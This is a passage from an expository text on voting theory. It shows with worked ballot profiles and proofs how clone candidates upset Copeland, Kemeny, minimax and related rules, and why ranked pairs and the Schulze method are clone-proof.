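His class election shows what he meant. Suppose again that his own 13 voters rank Michelle second, and that the class uses plurality after merging clones. Michelle beats Charlotte by 25 to 11 and then beats Tideman by 23 to 13. If one of Michelle's voters moves Tideman from third place to second, Michelle and Charlotte are no longer clones, so the method does not merge them, and Tideman wins with 13 first places to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Nobody's first choice has changed, and Michelle would still beat Tideman by 23 to 13. One such ballot would have the same effect in an electorate a million times larger with the same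 proportions. If there were a fourth candidate, one of Tideman's own supporters could prevent the merger without hurting Tideman by ranking that candidate between the two girls.

Tideman describes the problem geometrically for rules that depend only on the share of voters who submit each ranking. Every election is a point in a space of these shares, and each candidate wins in some region of it. Under most rules, crossing from one region to another means passing through some kind of tie. Testing for clones first gives the regions "ragged edges", because the test succeeds only where the share of ballots that separate the clones is exactly zero. Berker and colleagues have since developed a systematic way to merge clones, but it also has no effect unless the ballots contain exact clones.

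Tideman makes the same complaint about rules that first look for a Condorcet winner and use another method if there is none, such as Duncan Black's, which falls back on the Borda count. The complaint is weaker there because a small change in the votes can create or remove a Condorcet winner only if some head-to-head contest is close to a tie, whereas a single ballot can undo a clone set even when no contest is close.

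## Condorcet methods that duplicates can upset

Condorcet methods are harder to upset with duplicates than plurality or the Borda count. If someone copies a losing candidate, the Condorcet winner beats the copy too and still wins. If someone copies the Condorcet winner, one of the copies wins as long as it beats the other copies head to head. Exact ties aside, a copy can upset the result only when the original candidates form a majority cycle or when the copies form one among themselves. Copeland, Kemeny and several other methods fail in the first case, while minimax fails only in the second.

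### Splitting, lifting and crowding

Copies split a candidate's support under plurality, but under the Borda count a copy can help its original. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives an example with 100 voters, 62 of whom prefer a to b.

Suppose b's supporters nominate b2, whom every voter ranks just below b. Candidate a then gets 124 points, b gets 138 and b2 gets 38, so b wins although 62 of the 100 voters still prefer a. Every voter gives b an extra point for beating b2, but only those 62 give one to a. Each further copy gains b 38 points on a. Enough copies can overturn any lead, provided at least one voter prefers b. If 99 voters preferred a and one preferred b, b would need 99 copies to win.

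A Condorcet method avoids both faults here, because the 62 voters decide every contest between a version of a and a version of b.

Crowding requires a third candidate, v. Suppose v beats x, and y beats v. Adding a copy of v gives x another loss and y another win. If the method adds up wins or losses, y can overtake x even though no voter has changed their ranking of x and y.

### Counting one majority several times

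Tideman used a single profile of 48 voters to show that several rules fail:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

Candidates v and w are clones, and so are y and z. The margins are:

| | v | w | x | y | z | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v** | 0 | 2 | 18 | −14 | −14 | −8 |
| **w** | −2 | 0 | 18 | −14 | −14 | −12 |
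| **x** | −18 | −18 | 0 | 16 | 16 | −4 |
| **y** | 14 | 14 | −16 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| **z** | 14 | 14 | −16 | −2 | 0 | 10 |

With only v, x and y in the race, v beats x by 18, x beats y by 16, and y beats v by 14. Most of the methods below overrule the narrowest of these majorities and elect v. The other columns show what happens when w, z or both join:

| Method | v, x, y only | With w | With z | With w and z |
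|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | v, x, y | v, y | x, y | y |
| Black | v | y | x | y |
| Nanson | v | y | x | y |
| Simplified Dodgson | v | v | y | y |
| Kemeny | v | y | x | y |
| Minimax | v | v, w | v | v, w |

All three mechanisms appear here. Under Black, Nanson and Kemeny, adding w changes the winner from v to y, which is vote splitting. Adding z instead changes the winner from v to x. This is crowding, because z is a copy of neither v nor x. Under the simplified Dodgson rule, adding z makes y win.

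Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many rivals each one beats. With all five running, y wins because it beats v, w and z, and no one else beats more than two rivals. Without w, y ties with x at two wins each. Since w is a near-duplicate of v, including it in effect counts y's majority over v twice.

A campaign manager could exploit this deliberately. Elkind and colleagues use cloning to make a candidate from the uncovered set win under Copeland. They first clone the favoured candidate, which adds losses for everyone that candidate beats. They then make even more clones of those beaten candidates, which adds wins for the favourite. Anyone who beats the favourite loses to at least one of the beaten candidates, and so gains fewer wins from their clones. Tideman's profile is a small example of this method, in which both y and v, whom y beats, have a clone. Finding the smallest set of clones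 that works is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for every large election, but this gives little protection when there are only a few candidates.

With no Condorcet winner, Black's rule falls back on the Borda count, which ranks candidates by their average position, as some leaderboards do. With all five candidates, the Borda row sums are 14 for y and −4 for x. These sums count x's loss to v and y's win over v twice, once for each clone. Deleting w raises x's sum by 18 and lowers y's by 14, so x wins with 14 to y's 0.

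Nanson's rule eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score, recalculating the scores after each round. The average row sum is always zero, so candidates with negative sums drop out. With all five running, these are v, w and x, and y then beats z. Without w, only v and z drop out in the first round, and x then beats y by 16. When w runs, x is eliminated before it can face y alone because its loss to v is repeated against w.

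The Dodgson rule is named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), although Tideman notes that he did not propose it. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Tideman's simplified version adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the lowest total. With all five running, y has a total of 16, from a single loss to x, while v has 28, from losing to y and z by 14 each. If z withdraws, v's total falls to 14 and v wins.

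Kemeny's rule scores a ranking by adding the margins of all the majorities it respects and subtracting those it overrules. In a cycle of three groups, it overrules the majority with the smallest total. Copies increase these totals, because the rule counts every pair of candidates separately:

| Majority | v, x, y only | With w | With z | With w and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v's group over x | 18 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
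| x over y's group | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| y's group over v's group | 14 | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| Group ranked first | v's | y's | x | y's |

With all five candidates, y's majority over v appears four times, since y and z each beat both v and w, so the narrowest majority in the cycle has the largest total. Tideman's comparison removes both w and z, which changes the winner from y to v. Removing only w also changes the winner, to x.

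In a three-candidate cycle, adding one copy of a candidate is enough to change the Kemeny winner whenever the narrowest majority is more than half the size of the next narrowest. The copied candidate must be either the winner or the candidate who beats the winner, depending on which majority is second narrowest. How the voters order the copy and the original does not matter.

Minimax doesn't add margins, so losing to two copies by 14 each is no worse than losing to one by 14. Therefore v keeps its place throughout and ties with w when w runs.

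### Cycles among the clones

Tideman needed a different profile, with 27 voters, to upset minimax:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | y, w, x, z |
| 5 | z, w, x, y |
| 4 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | z, y, w, x |

Here w, x and y are clones. Each of them beats z by 15 votes to 12, a margin of 3. Among the clones, w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13, and y beats w by 5. The worst defeats are 5 for w, 9 for x, 13 for y and 3 for z. z wins because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though it loses to every other candidate and is last on 15 of the 27 ballots.

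If w withdraws, x beats both remaining candidates and wins. If x withdraws instead, y wins, and if y withdraws, w wins. So z can win only when all three clones run. Minimax penalizes the clones for their defeats by one another, while it counts z's defeat by the clones only once, not three times.

Two clones cannot cause this problem. At least one of them does not lose to the other, so its worst defeat is the same as if it had run alone. The outsiders' worst defeats do not change either, because both clones have the same margin against each outsider. With three clones, each can lose to another. An outsider can then take the win from the group if its worst defeat is narrower than every clone's.

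Elkind and colleagues give a formula for the number of clones required. Suppose a losing candidate gets s of the n votes in its worst head-to-head contest. Lowering a stronger rival's worst result to that level takes n/s clones of the rival, rounded up, and the voters must rank the clones in a suitable cycle. If the candidate lost that contest, s is less than half of n, so at least three clones are needed. In Tideman's example, z gets 12 of 27 votes, and 27/12 rounds up to 3. A candidate with only 10% of the votes in its worst contest would need ten clones of every stronger rival.

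Young's rule, which H. Peyton Young proposed in 1977, behaves the same way. It elects the candidate who needs the fewest ballots removed to become the Condorcet winner, and it allows fractions of a ballot. In the 27-voter profile, z needs just over 3 ballots removed, against just over 5 for w, 9 for x and 13 for y. So z wins, but without w the rule elects x, who then needs no removals. A pair of clones cannot upset the rule because, whichever ballots remain, one of the two at least ties with the other.

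Limiting minimax to the Smith set would exclude z and repair this example, but Tideman found another in which the modified rule also fails.

### The case for Kemeny

The main defence of Kemeny's rule is based on the idea that the candidates have a correct order, which voters sometimes misjudge, and that voting is a way to find it. On this view, the best rule is a *maximum-likelihood* rule, which picks the ranking that would make the observed votes most probable.

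Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates this with 60 voters judging which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar: more police (a), longer prison sentences (b) or training for ex-convicts (c). They prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Assume that a voter judges any pair correctly with probability p greater than one half, and that all judgements are independent.

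If the correct order is a, b, c, then 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 pairwise judgements are right and 80 are wrong, so the probability of the votes is proportional to p¹⁰⁰(1 − p)⁸⁰. If the correct order is b, c, a, then 104 judgements are right, and the probability is proportional to p¹⁰⁴(1 − p)⁷⁶. No order does better. When p is 0.6, the votes are about five times as probable under b, c, a as under a, b, c. In general, the most likely order is the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgements, which is Kemeny's ranking.

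Clones break the assumption that judgements about different pairs are independent. In the 48-voter profile, 31 voters rank y and z above v and w. The calculation counts each of those ballots as four pieces of evidence, but a voter who sees y and z as duplicates, and v and w as duplicates, has made only one judgement. The argument therefore does not support Kemeny's multiple counting of true duplicates. It is more persuasive for distinct options, such as the three crime policies, where a voter could be right about one pair and wrong about another.

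The maximum-likelihood argument also depends on what voters are trying to find and how they make mistakes. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, observes that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best candidate, even though Kemeny's finds the most likely ranking. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, shows that every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood rule for some pattern of errors if voters' mistakes can depend on one another, but that only some common rules are if votes are independent.

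Kemeny's rule can also be defended without assuming that a correct order exists. It is the only ranking rule that is anonymous and neutral, respects unanimous preferences, and satisfies both Young's local independence condition and *reinforcement*. Reinforcement means that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same ranking, they also arrive at it when they vote together. Since Kemeny's rule is not clone-proof, any clone-proof ranking rule must lack at least one of these five properties.

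Local independence does protect against some strategic nominations. In Young's example with 100 voters, the Borda count ranks three serious options b, a, c. Adding three weaker options that each lose to all the serious ones reverses that order to c, a, b. Kemeny's rule ranks the serious options a, b, c in both cases.

### The case for minimax

The main argument for minimax is that its winner comes closest to beating every other candidate. Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, calls this principle minimum change. When there is no Condorcet winner, minimax elects the candidate whose largest pairwise defeat is smallest.

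His central example is a mayoral election with 605 voters, in which A, B and C each favour a different site for a park, and D wants further study. D comes first on 302 ballots and last on 303, so D loses to each rival by one vote. The other three form a cycle in which C beats A by 201 votes, A beats B by 201, and B beats C by 203. If one voter moved D from last place to first, D would beat everyone, whereas each of the others would need more than 100 voters to change their ballots. Minimax, Young and Dodgson elect D, while ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny and Copeland do not.

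No voter ranks D between the others, so A, B and C are clones. If only one of them ran, that candidate would beat D by 303 to 302, so a clone-proof rule must elect one of the three. Darlington replies that candidates who beat one another by about two to one are not near-duplicates in any ordinary sense. He makes the same objection to Tideman's 27-voter profile, where the margins between clones are 19%, 33% and 48% of the voters.

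He proposes to count candidates as clones only if every margin between them is smaller than every margin between a clone and an outsider. Minimax would then pass the test. If the group lost to an outsider, that loss would be larger than any loss within the group, so contests between clones would not affect their scores. If the group beat every outsider, each outsider's worst defeat would be larger than any clone's.

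The reply gives a reasonable account of what "similar" means, but Darlington's definition excludes too much. In Tideman's class election, if his own voters rank Michelle second, she beats Charlotte by 14 votes, while each girl beats Tideman by only 10. The two girls would then not count as clones, and the criterion would not cover a standard case of vote splitting. Voters who agree on rejecting an outsider can disagree strongly about which alternative is best, and that disagreement lets the outsider win.

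A better defence of minimax is that its failures are rare. Suppose a million voters order three true duplicates at random. The duplicates form a cycle about 9% of the time, but the margins between them are typically around 1,000 votes or less. An outsider could benefit only if its own worst defeat were narrower than that, so the election would have to be within roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Cycles with larger margins require voters to have real, circular disagreements about the clones, as in the park example, which Darlington himself calls contrived. A party would find it hard to create such a cycle deliberately by nominating three similar candidates.

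Tideman's later work is consistent with this. According to Darlington, Tideman's 2006 book places minimax in the top tier of five for voting rules, alongside ranked pairs and Schulze.

Copeland, Black, Nanson and Kemeny also rarely fail in public elections, because majority cycles are rare there. Where cycles are common, adding a single clone can change their result no matter how voters rank it against the original, while minimax fails only when there are at least three clones with a sufficiently large cycle among them.

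## Ranked pairs

Tideman examined 13 existing voting rules and found only two clone-proof ones. One was instant-runoff voting, which can reject a Condorcet winner and can make a winner lose because some voters moved that candidate up. The other was Thomas Schwartz's GOCHA rule, which returns a tie whenever the leading candidates form a cycle. Tideman wanted a clone-proof Condorcet method in which moving a candidate up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose, and one extra ballot can always break a tie. He proposed ranked pairs, which meets all these requirements except in some elections with equal margins. A later change to the tie-break removed this exception.

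### The procedure

Ranked pairs builds a ranking from the head-to-head majorities, starting with the largest:

1. Sort the pairs of candidates by margin, from largest to smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in each majority, so that its winner must finish above its loser.
3. Skip any majority that would close a cycle with those already locked in.
4. The locked majorities determine a complete ranking, and the candidate at the top wins.

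In the 12-voter cycle, b beats c by 6, a beats b by 4 and c beats a by 2. The method locks in the first two majorities, which put a above b and b above c. It then skips c's majority over a, so a wins. A Condorcet winner always finishes first, because a cycle can't include a candidate whom nobody beats.

Tideman compares the procedure to minimax, applied to rankings instead of candidates. Ranked pairs looks for a ranking that overrules only small majorities.

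### A cycle within a cycle

Limiting minimax to the Smith set does not make it clone-proof. Tideman showed this with 27 voters and three clones, v, w and x:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 3 | z, y, v, w, x |
| 6 | y, z, w, x, v |
| 3 | w, x, v, z, y |
| 5 | z, x, v, w, y |
| 3 | y, x, v, w, z |

The clones v, w and x form what Tideman calls a "deep cycle", in which w beats x by 11, v beats w by 9, and x beats v by 7. Each clone also belongs to a shallow cycle with the outsiders y and z, in which the clone beats y by 3, y beats z by 5, and z beats the clone by one vote.

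All five candidates are in the Smith set, so the restriction excludes nobody. The worst defeats are 7 for v, 9 for w, 11 for x, 3 for y and 5 for z, so minimax elects y. If v withdraws, w's worst defeat falls from 9 to 1, and w wins.

Ranked pairs handles the same majorities as follows:

| Majority | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| w over x | 11 | locked in |
| v over w | 9 | locked in |
| x over v | 7 | skipped, since v is above w and w is above x |
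| y over z | 5 | locked in |
| v, w and x over y | 3 each | locked in |
| z over v, w and x | 1 each | skipped, since each clone is above y and y is above z |

The final ranking is v, w, x, y, z. Removing any one clone leaves another clone in first place:

| Candidates | Minimax | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All five | y | v |
| Without v | w | w |
| Without w | x | x |
| Without x | v | v |

Ranked pairs also gives stable results in Tideman's two earlier profiles. In the 48-voter profile where Copeland and Kemeny fail, it elects v whether or not the clones w and z run. In the four-candidate profile where minimax fails, it elects one of the three clones no matter which one withdraws.

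### Why outsiders cannot separate clones

Tideman's proof assumes that no head-to-head contest is tied and that no two margins are equal except because of clones. Clones always create some equal margins, because each clone has the same margin against any given candidate outside the clone set.

The proof depends on how ranked pairs compares two rankings. When the ranking it produces differs from another ranking, the ranked pairs ranking respects the largest majority on which they disagree, provided there is only one of that size. This is because the method skips a majority only when a chain of majorities at least as large contradicts it. If it had skipped this one, the other ranking would agree with the whole chain and would also have to overrule that majority, so the two rankings would not disagree on it.

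Suppose the method ranked clone c above clone d, with some outsiders but no other clones between them. Let o be the one of these outsiders with the widest margin against the clones, whether a win or a loss.

- If the clones beat o, move d up to the place just below c. This changes only d's contests with the outsiders in the gap. The largest of those majorities is d's win over o, which the new ranking respects and the old one did not.
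- If o beats the clones, move c down to the place just above d. The largest majority affected is now o's win over c, which again only the new ranking respects.

Either way, the original ranking loses the comparison, so ranked pairs cannot have produced it. The clones must therefore finish together, as a block.

Once the clones form a block, placing the block among the outsiders and ordering the clones inside it are separate problems. Reordering the clones does not affect their contests with outsiders, moving the block does not affect the contests between clones, and the block's margins against the outsiders are the same whichever clones are present. Ranked pairs therefore solves the two problems independently. In the 27-voter example, the margins of 5, 3 and 1 put the block above y and z, and the margins of 11, 9 and 7 order the clones v, w, x. If v withdraws, only the order inside the block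 can change. Minimax does not separate the two problems, because a clone's worst defeat may come from another clone.

Ranked pairs is clone-proof for the whole ranking as well as the winner. It passes the strictest version of clone-proofness for rankings, which requires clones to stay together.

A similar argument applies to any group of candidates in consecutive places, even if they are not clones. Rearranging them affects only the contests among them, so they are already in the order that ranked pairs would give them if they were the only candidates. Deleting the first or last candidate therefore leaves the others in the same order, as Young's local independence condition requires. Ranked pairs has all but one of the five properties that together single out Kemeny's rule. It lacks reinforcement, so two groups that agree on a ranking may get a different one when they vote together.

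### When margins are equal

If several majorities have the same margin, the order in which the method considers them can change the winner. Tideman's original version counts a candidate as a winner if they win under at least one order. Researchers now call this parallel-universe tie-breaking.

Tideman knew that ties could separate clones. Suppose three voters rank four candidates in the orders w, x, y, z; x, y, z, w; and z, y, w, x. Here y and z are clones, and every margin is 1. If the method first considers z over w, w over x and x over y, the ranking is z, w, x, y, with both outsiders between the clones. The separation does no harm here, because w, x and a clone can each win whether one clone runs or both do. Tideman looked for an example where separation did harm, found none, and conjectured that none existed.

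Zavist and Tideman refuted the conjecture two years later with nine voters and seven candidates, of whom b and b′ are clones:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, e, b, b′, f, a, c |
| 2 | e, b, b′, f, c, a, d |
| 3 | b, b′, f, c, a, d, e |
| 4 | c, f, a, d, e, b, b′ |
| 5 | d, c, a, e, b, b′, f |
| 6 | a, b′, b, c, d, e, f |
| 7 | a, c, b′, b, d, e, f |
| 8 | f, e, a, c, b′, b, d |
| 9 | f, e, b′, b, d, c, a |

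Ten of the 21 contests have a margin of 3, and the other eleven have a margin of 1. The majorities of 3 are:

- a, b, b′ and c over d
- d over e
- e over b and b′
- b and b′ over f
- f over a

Two candidates could prevent a from winning. The first is f, who beats a by 3. The method will skip that majority only if it has already locked in a chain of equally large majorities from a to f. The only such chains go from a to d to e, then to either b or b′, and then to f. The second is c, who beats a by 1. To overcome that, a needs a chain to c, and the chain from a to b to c is enough because both of its majorities have a margin of 1.

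Without b′, a cannot have both chains. The first chain puts b below d, and c always finishes above d because c beats d by 3 and nobody beats c by more than 1. So b finishes below c and cannot connect a to c. The method then locks in c's majority over a, and c wins. Other tie-breaks can elect b, e or f, but none can elect a.

With b′ in the race, the tie-break can use one clone for each chain. It takes e over b′ and b′ over f early, which completes the chain from a to f. It also takes b over d before e over b, which keeps b above d. The method can then lock in the smaller majorities of a over b and b over c, and it skips c over a. The final ranking is a, b, c, d, e, b′, f.

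Adding a copy of b has therefore let an outsider, a, tie for first place, which violates the outsider condition. This can change who wins if a randomly drawn voter chooses among the tied candidates, as Tideman recommended. Voters 6 and 7 rank a first, and every other voter ranks another tied candidate above a. So a has a 2 in 9 chance of winning with b′ in the race and no chance without b′.

### Stacks

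To prove results about ties, Zavist and Tideman needed a way to recognise a ranked pairs ranking without running through every possible order of the majorities. They call a ranking a *stack* if it has an answer to every majority that it overrules. Suppose y beats x, but the ranking puts x above y. There must then be a chain of candidates running down the ranking from x to y,

x = a₁, a₂, …, aₖ = y, with M(aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁) ≥ M(y, x) at every step.

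When ranked pairs overrules a majority, a chain of candidates leads from the loser of that majority to its winner, and each candidate in the chain beats the next by at least the margin of that majority. In the five-candidate example, the ranking v, w, x, y, z overrules x's 7-vote majority over v because v beats w by 9 and w beats x by 11. It also overrules z's one-vote majority over v because v beats y by 3 and y beats z by 5.

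The stacks are exactly the rankings that the procedure can produce under some tie-break, so a candidate wins under the original version if and only if it is at the top of some stack.

Suppose a stack includes only one member of a clone set, and we replace that member with the whole set, ordered as a stack of its own. Any chain that ran through the single clone can run through any of the others, because their margins against outsiders are the same. The result is therefore still a stack, with the same outsider or a member of the clone set on top. So replacing a candidate with several clones never removes an outsider from the set of winners. The original version can fail the clone test only by adding winners, as it adds candidate a in the nine-voter example.

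The reverse step, merging the clones back into one candidate, works only if the clones are consecutive in the stack. In the ranking a, b, c, d, e, b′, f, other candidates separate the clones b and b′, so no single candidate could take both their places. A repair must therefore exclude such rankings.

### Breaking ties with one ballot

Zavist and Tideman's repair uses a single voter's ballot to order tied majorities. It writes each pair with the voter's preferred candidate first. It then sorts the tied pairs by where the voter ranks the first candidate, and pairs with the same first candidate by where the voter ranks the second. If the voter ranks a, b, c, the order is ab, ac, bc. If two candidates tie head to head, the method treats the one this voter prefers as the winner.

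An order made in this way is *impartial*. If it puts the contest between w and z ahead of the one between x and z, it also puts w's contest with any other common opponent ahead of x's. The tie-break that elected a was not impartial, because it put the contest between b and d ahead of the one between b′ and d, but the contest between b′ and e ahead of the one between b and e.

Impartiality prevents outsiders from separating the clones. Suppose again that some outsiders finish between clone c above and clone d below. Let o be the outsider in this gap whose contest with d comes up first. The clones have equal margins against outsiders, and the tie-break is impartial, so o's contest with c also comes up before c's contests with the other outsiders in the gap. No chain through the gap can yet have overridden either of o's contests, so the ranking must follow both results. This means that c does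 not lose to o, and o does not lose to d. Since c and d have the same margin against o, both contests must be exact ties. The tie-breaking ballot would then have to rank o between c and d, which is impossible because no ballot ranks an outsider between clones.

The order has to come from an actual ballot, not an arbitrary list of candidates, as the three-voter example with clones y and z shows. Suppose the tie-break uses the fixed list y, x, w, z. The resulting order is impartial, and the ranking x, y, z, w keeps the clones together. But if y withdraws, the list becomes x, w, z, and the winner changes from x to w. The block's contests came up early because y headed the list, but they come up late once only z is left, because z is last. On a voter's ballot, y and z are adjacent, so removing one cannot move the block past an outsider.

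Zavist and Tideman merge the clones in a stack that keeps them together and show that the merged ranking is still a stack. This alone guarantees only that the same outsider can win under *some* tie-break after a clone withdraws. Berker and colleagues define stacks relative to one particular order of the pairs, which lets them prove that the outsider still wins when the same voter's tie-break is used before and after the withdrawal.

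The chosen voter's ballot can break a tie in favor of that voter's last choice. If z withdraws in the three-voter example, the ballots are w, x, y; x, y, w; and y, w, x, and every margin is 1. If the first ballot breaks the tie, the method starts with the two contests that involve w. It locks in w over x and y over w, then skips x over y, so the winner is y, that voter's last choice. Each of the other two ballots also elects its voter's last choice.

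### What each version costs

A rule that always breaks ties with the same voter's ballot isn't anonymous. Holliday and Pacuit report a remedy that Tideman suggested to them, which is to run the count once with each voter as the tie-breaker and declare a tie among all the candidates who win at least once. A candidate outside the clone set who wins with a given voter's ballot still wins with that ballot after a clone withdraws, so the combined rule is clone-proof too. In the nine-voter example, no tie-break elects a when b′ is absent, so no voter's ballot can elect a when b′ runs, and a is never among the winners.

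| Version | Clone-proof | Treats voters alike | Treats candidates alike | Finding all winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible tie-break | no | yes | yes | NP-hard |
| One fixed list of candidates | no | yes | no | fast |
| One voter's ballot | yes | no | yes | fast |
| Union over all voters' ballots | yes | yes | yes | fast |

The union can be smaller than the set of winners in the original version. If one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks c, b, a, the original version returns all three candidates, while the union returns only a and c. However, the union loses composition consistency, which the one-voter version has.

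The original version is hard to compute because there are many possible tie-breaking orders. In *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, Brill and Fischer proved that deciding whether a candidate can win under some tie-break is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into an election in which a candidate d can win exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. Each variable becomes a cycle of four candidates with margins of 4, 2, 4 and 2. The method locks in both majorities of 4 and must then skip one of the majorities of 2. The choice of which one to skip sets the variable to true or false. Each clause becomes a candidate who beats d by 2, and d can overcome that defeat only with a chain through a variable whose value satisfies the clause.

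Only finding *all* the winners is hard. Any single tie-break quickly yields one of them, and Brill and Fischer note that checking whether a given ranking is a stack is also easy. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) shows that finding the winner for a fixed tie-breaking order is P-complete. This takes polynomial time, but running many processors in parallel probably cannot speed it up much.

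The hardness shows up in small elections. In *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method*, Döring, Malanowski and Neubert (2025) ran a brute-force program on simulated elections with 10 to 200 voters and no Condorcet winner. With seven or more candidates, the program repeatedly exceeded its 30-minute limit. They did not test a faster published algorithm for the same task. For River, a simplified relative of ranked pairs, they found an algorithm that does this task in polynomial time. Holliday and Pacuit limited their simulations of ranked pairs to six or seven candidates because of the computation required.

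How much this matters depends mostly on the number of voters. Seven candidates have 21 contests, and with fewer than 41 voters, fewer than 21 different winning margins are possible, so a tie is certain. A committee that ranks many options will therefore need a tie-break. Brill and Fischer expect few ties when voters greatly outnumber candidates, as in most public elections, and the versions then nearly always agree.

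Drawing the tie-breaking voter at random *before* the count suits an election that must end with one winner. Brill and Fischer point out that this procedure is fast and treats all voters and candidates alike. It is also clone-proof in its probabilities, since each outsider wins with the same ballots whether or not a clone runs. Drawing the voter after the count, as Tideman first proposed, brings back both problems of the original version. The count must find every tied winner, and the winners may include someone like a. An equal lottery among the winners in the union would still reward cloning, because different ballots may elect different clones.

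## Schulze and other clone-proof Condorcet methods

When margins are equal, the result of ranked pairs can depend on the order in which it processes them. The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997, does not depend on such an order, so it needs no tie-break to be clone-proof in every profile. It compares two candidates by the chains of majorities that connect them, including chains through other candidates.

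### How the Schulze method works

A *path* from x to y is a chain of candidates in which each one beats the next, starting with x and ending with y. A path is only as strong as its smallest margin. Write P(x, y) for the strength of the strongest path from x to y, or zero if no path exists. The method ranks x above y if

P(x, y) > P(y, x).

A candidate wins if nobody ranks above them.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* illustrates this with 21 voters:

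| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | a, c, d, b |
| 2 | b, a, d, c |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 4 | d, b, a, c |
| 3 | d, c, b, a |

Candidate d beats b by 17, c beats b by 9, a beats c by 7, b beats a by 5, c beats d by 3, and d beats a by 1, so every candidate loses to at least one other.

Although a loses to b by 5, a beats c by 7 and c beats b by 9, which gives a path from a to b of strength 7. The strongest path from b to a is the direct win of 5, so a ranks above b. The full table gives the strength of the strongest path from the candidate in each row to the candidate in each column:

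| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **b** | 5 | – | 5 | 3 |
| **c** | 5 | 9 | – | 3 |
| **d** | 5 | 17 | 5 | – |

The paths from d have strengths of 5, 17 and 5, and every path back to d has a strength of 3, so d wins. The other comparisons complete the ranking d, a, c, b.

These comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose x ranks above y, and y above z. Joining the strongest path from x to y with the strongest path from y to z gives a path from x to z at least as strong as the weaker of the two. If z had a path back to x at least as strong as the strongest one from x to z, then y could reach x through z, and z could reach y through x. One of these routes would be at least as strong as the strongest path in the opposite direction, which contradicts one of the original comparisons.

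A standard algorithm finds all the strengths in time that grows with the cube of the number of candidates. It starts with the direct margins, then takes each candidate in turn as a possible stopover and checks, for each ordered pair of the others, whether a route through that candidate is stronger than the best one found so far. This example needs 24 checks.

A single comparison is also easy to verify by hand. Candidate d ranks above a because the path d, b, a has strength 5 and no candidate beats d by more than 3.

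### Why clones do not matter

Suppose that a clone set takes the place of a single candidate, k. Each clone has the same margin against any given outsider as k had. The proof compares paths in the two elections:

1. *From an outsider to the clones.* A path from an outsider to k becomes an equally strong path to any clone we put in k's place. In the other direction, take a path from the outsider to a clone, cut it at the first clone it reaches, and put k there. Dropping links cannot weaken a path. The outsider's strongest path to every clone is therefore exactly as strong as its strongest path to k.
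2. *From the clones to an outsider.* The same argument works in reverse, keeping only the part of the path after the last clone.
3. *Between two outsiders.* If a path runs through several clones, replace the whole stretch from the first clone to the last with k. This only drops links. Any one clone can likewise replace k.

So the comparisons between outsiders stay the same, and an outsider ranks above every clone if it ranked above k, and above none of them otherwise. If k was a winner, no outsider ranks above any clone. Because the comparisons contain no cycles, at least one clone also has no other clone above it, and that clone wins. If some outsider ranked above k, it ranks above every clone, so no clone can win. Deleting one clone from a larger set of clones doesn't affect the outsiders, because their results before and after the deletion both match those in the election with k alone.

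Tideman's 27-voter profile with the "deep cycle" among the clones v, w and x illustrates this argument. The path z, v, w, x, y has margins of 1, 9, 11 and 3, so its strength is 1. Removing w and x leaves the path z, v, y, which has margins of 1 and 3 and therefore the same strength. Every clone has a path of strength 3 to y, but y has only a path of strength 1 back. Minimax elects y, while the Schulze method elects v, or w if v withdraws.

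This proof takes some thought, but it is easier to see why clones do no harm under instant-runoff voting. *Obvious Independence of Clones* sets a stricter standard, which requires the count to proceed in rounds that make it apparent that clones do no harm. Ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting meet this standard because they have natural rounds. Ranked pairs locks in one majority per round, and instant-runoff voting eliminates one candidate per round. The Schulze method does not meet it because the method doesn't specify an order for comparing path strengths. This makes it harder for voters to see that the method is clone-proof, but it doesn't affect the results.

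Schulze considers clone-proofness especially valuable in referendums, because anyone can draft several versions of a proposal. When a Canadian city chose its name in 1969, "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for "Lakehead" and 8,377 for "The Lakehead". If supporters of each Lakehead version preferred the other to "Thunder Bay", either version would have beaten "Thunder Bay" by 23,679 to 15,870 in a two-way vote.

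By Schulze's count, more than 200 organisations with over 4 million members used his method as of October 2026. The software project Debian adopted it in 2003, and the Spanish city of Silla has used it for referendums since 2016.

### Between minimax and ranked pairs

The Schulze method can be seen as a repair of minimax that applies the same idea to groups of candidates. A group's worst defeat is the largest margin by which any outsider beats a member. Schulze proved that the method's winner always belongs to a group whose worst defeat is as small as possible. In the deep-cycle profile, the worst defeat is 1 for the group of v, w and x, and 3 for y alone. Defeats inside the group do not count, so clones cannot hurt one another as they can under minimax.

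The two methods rarely disagree. Schulze cites random simulations from 2009 in which they gave the same result almost 99% of the time.

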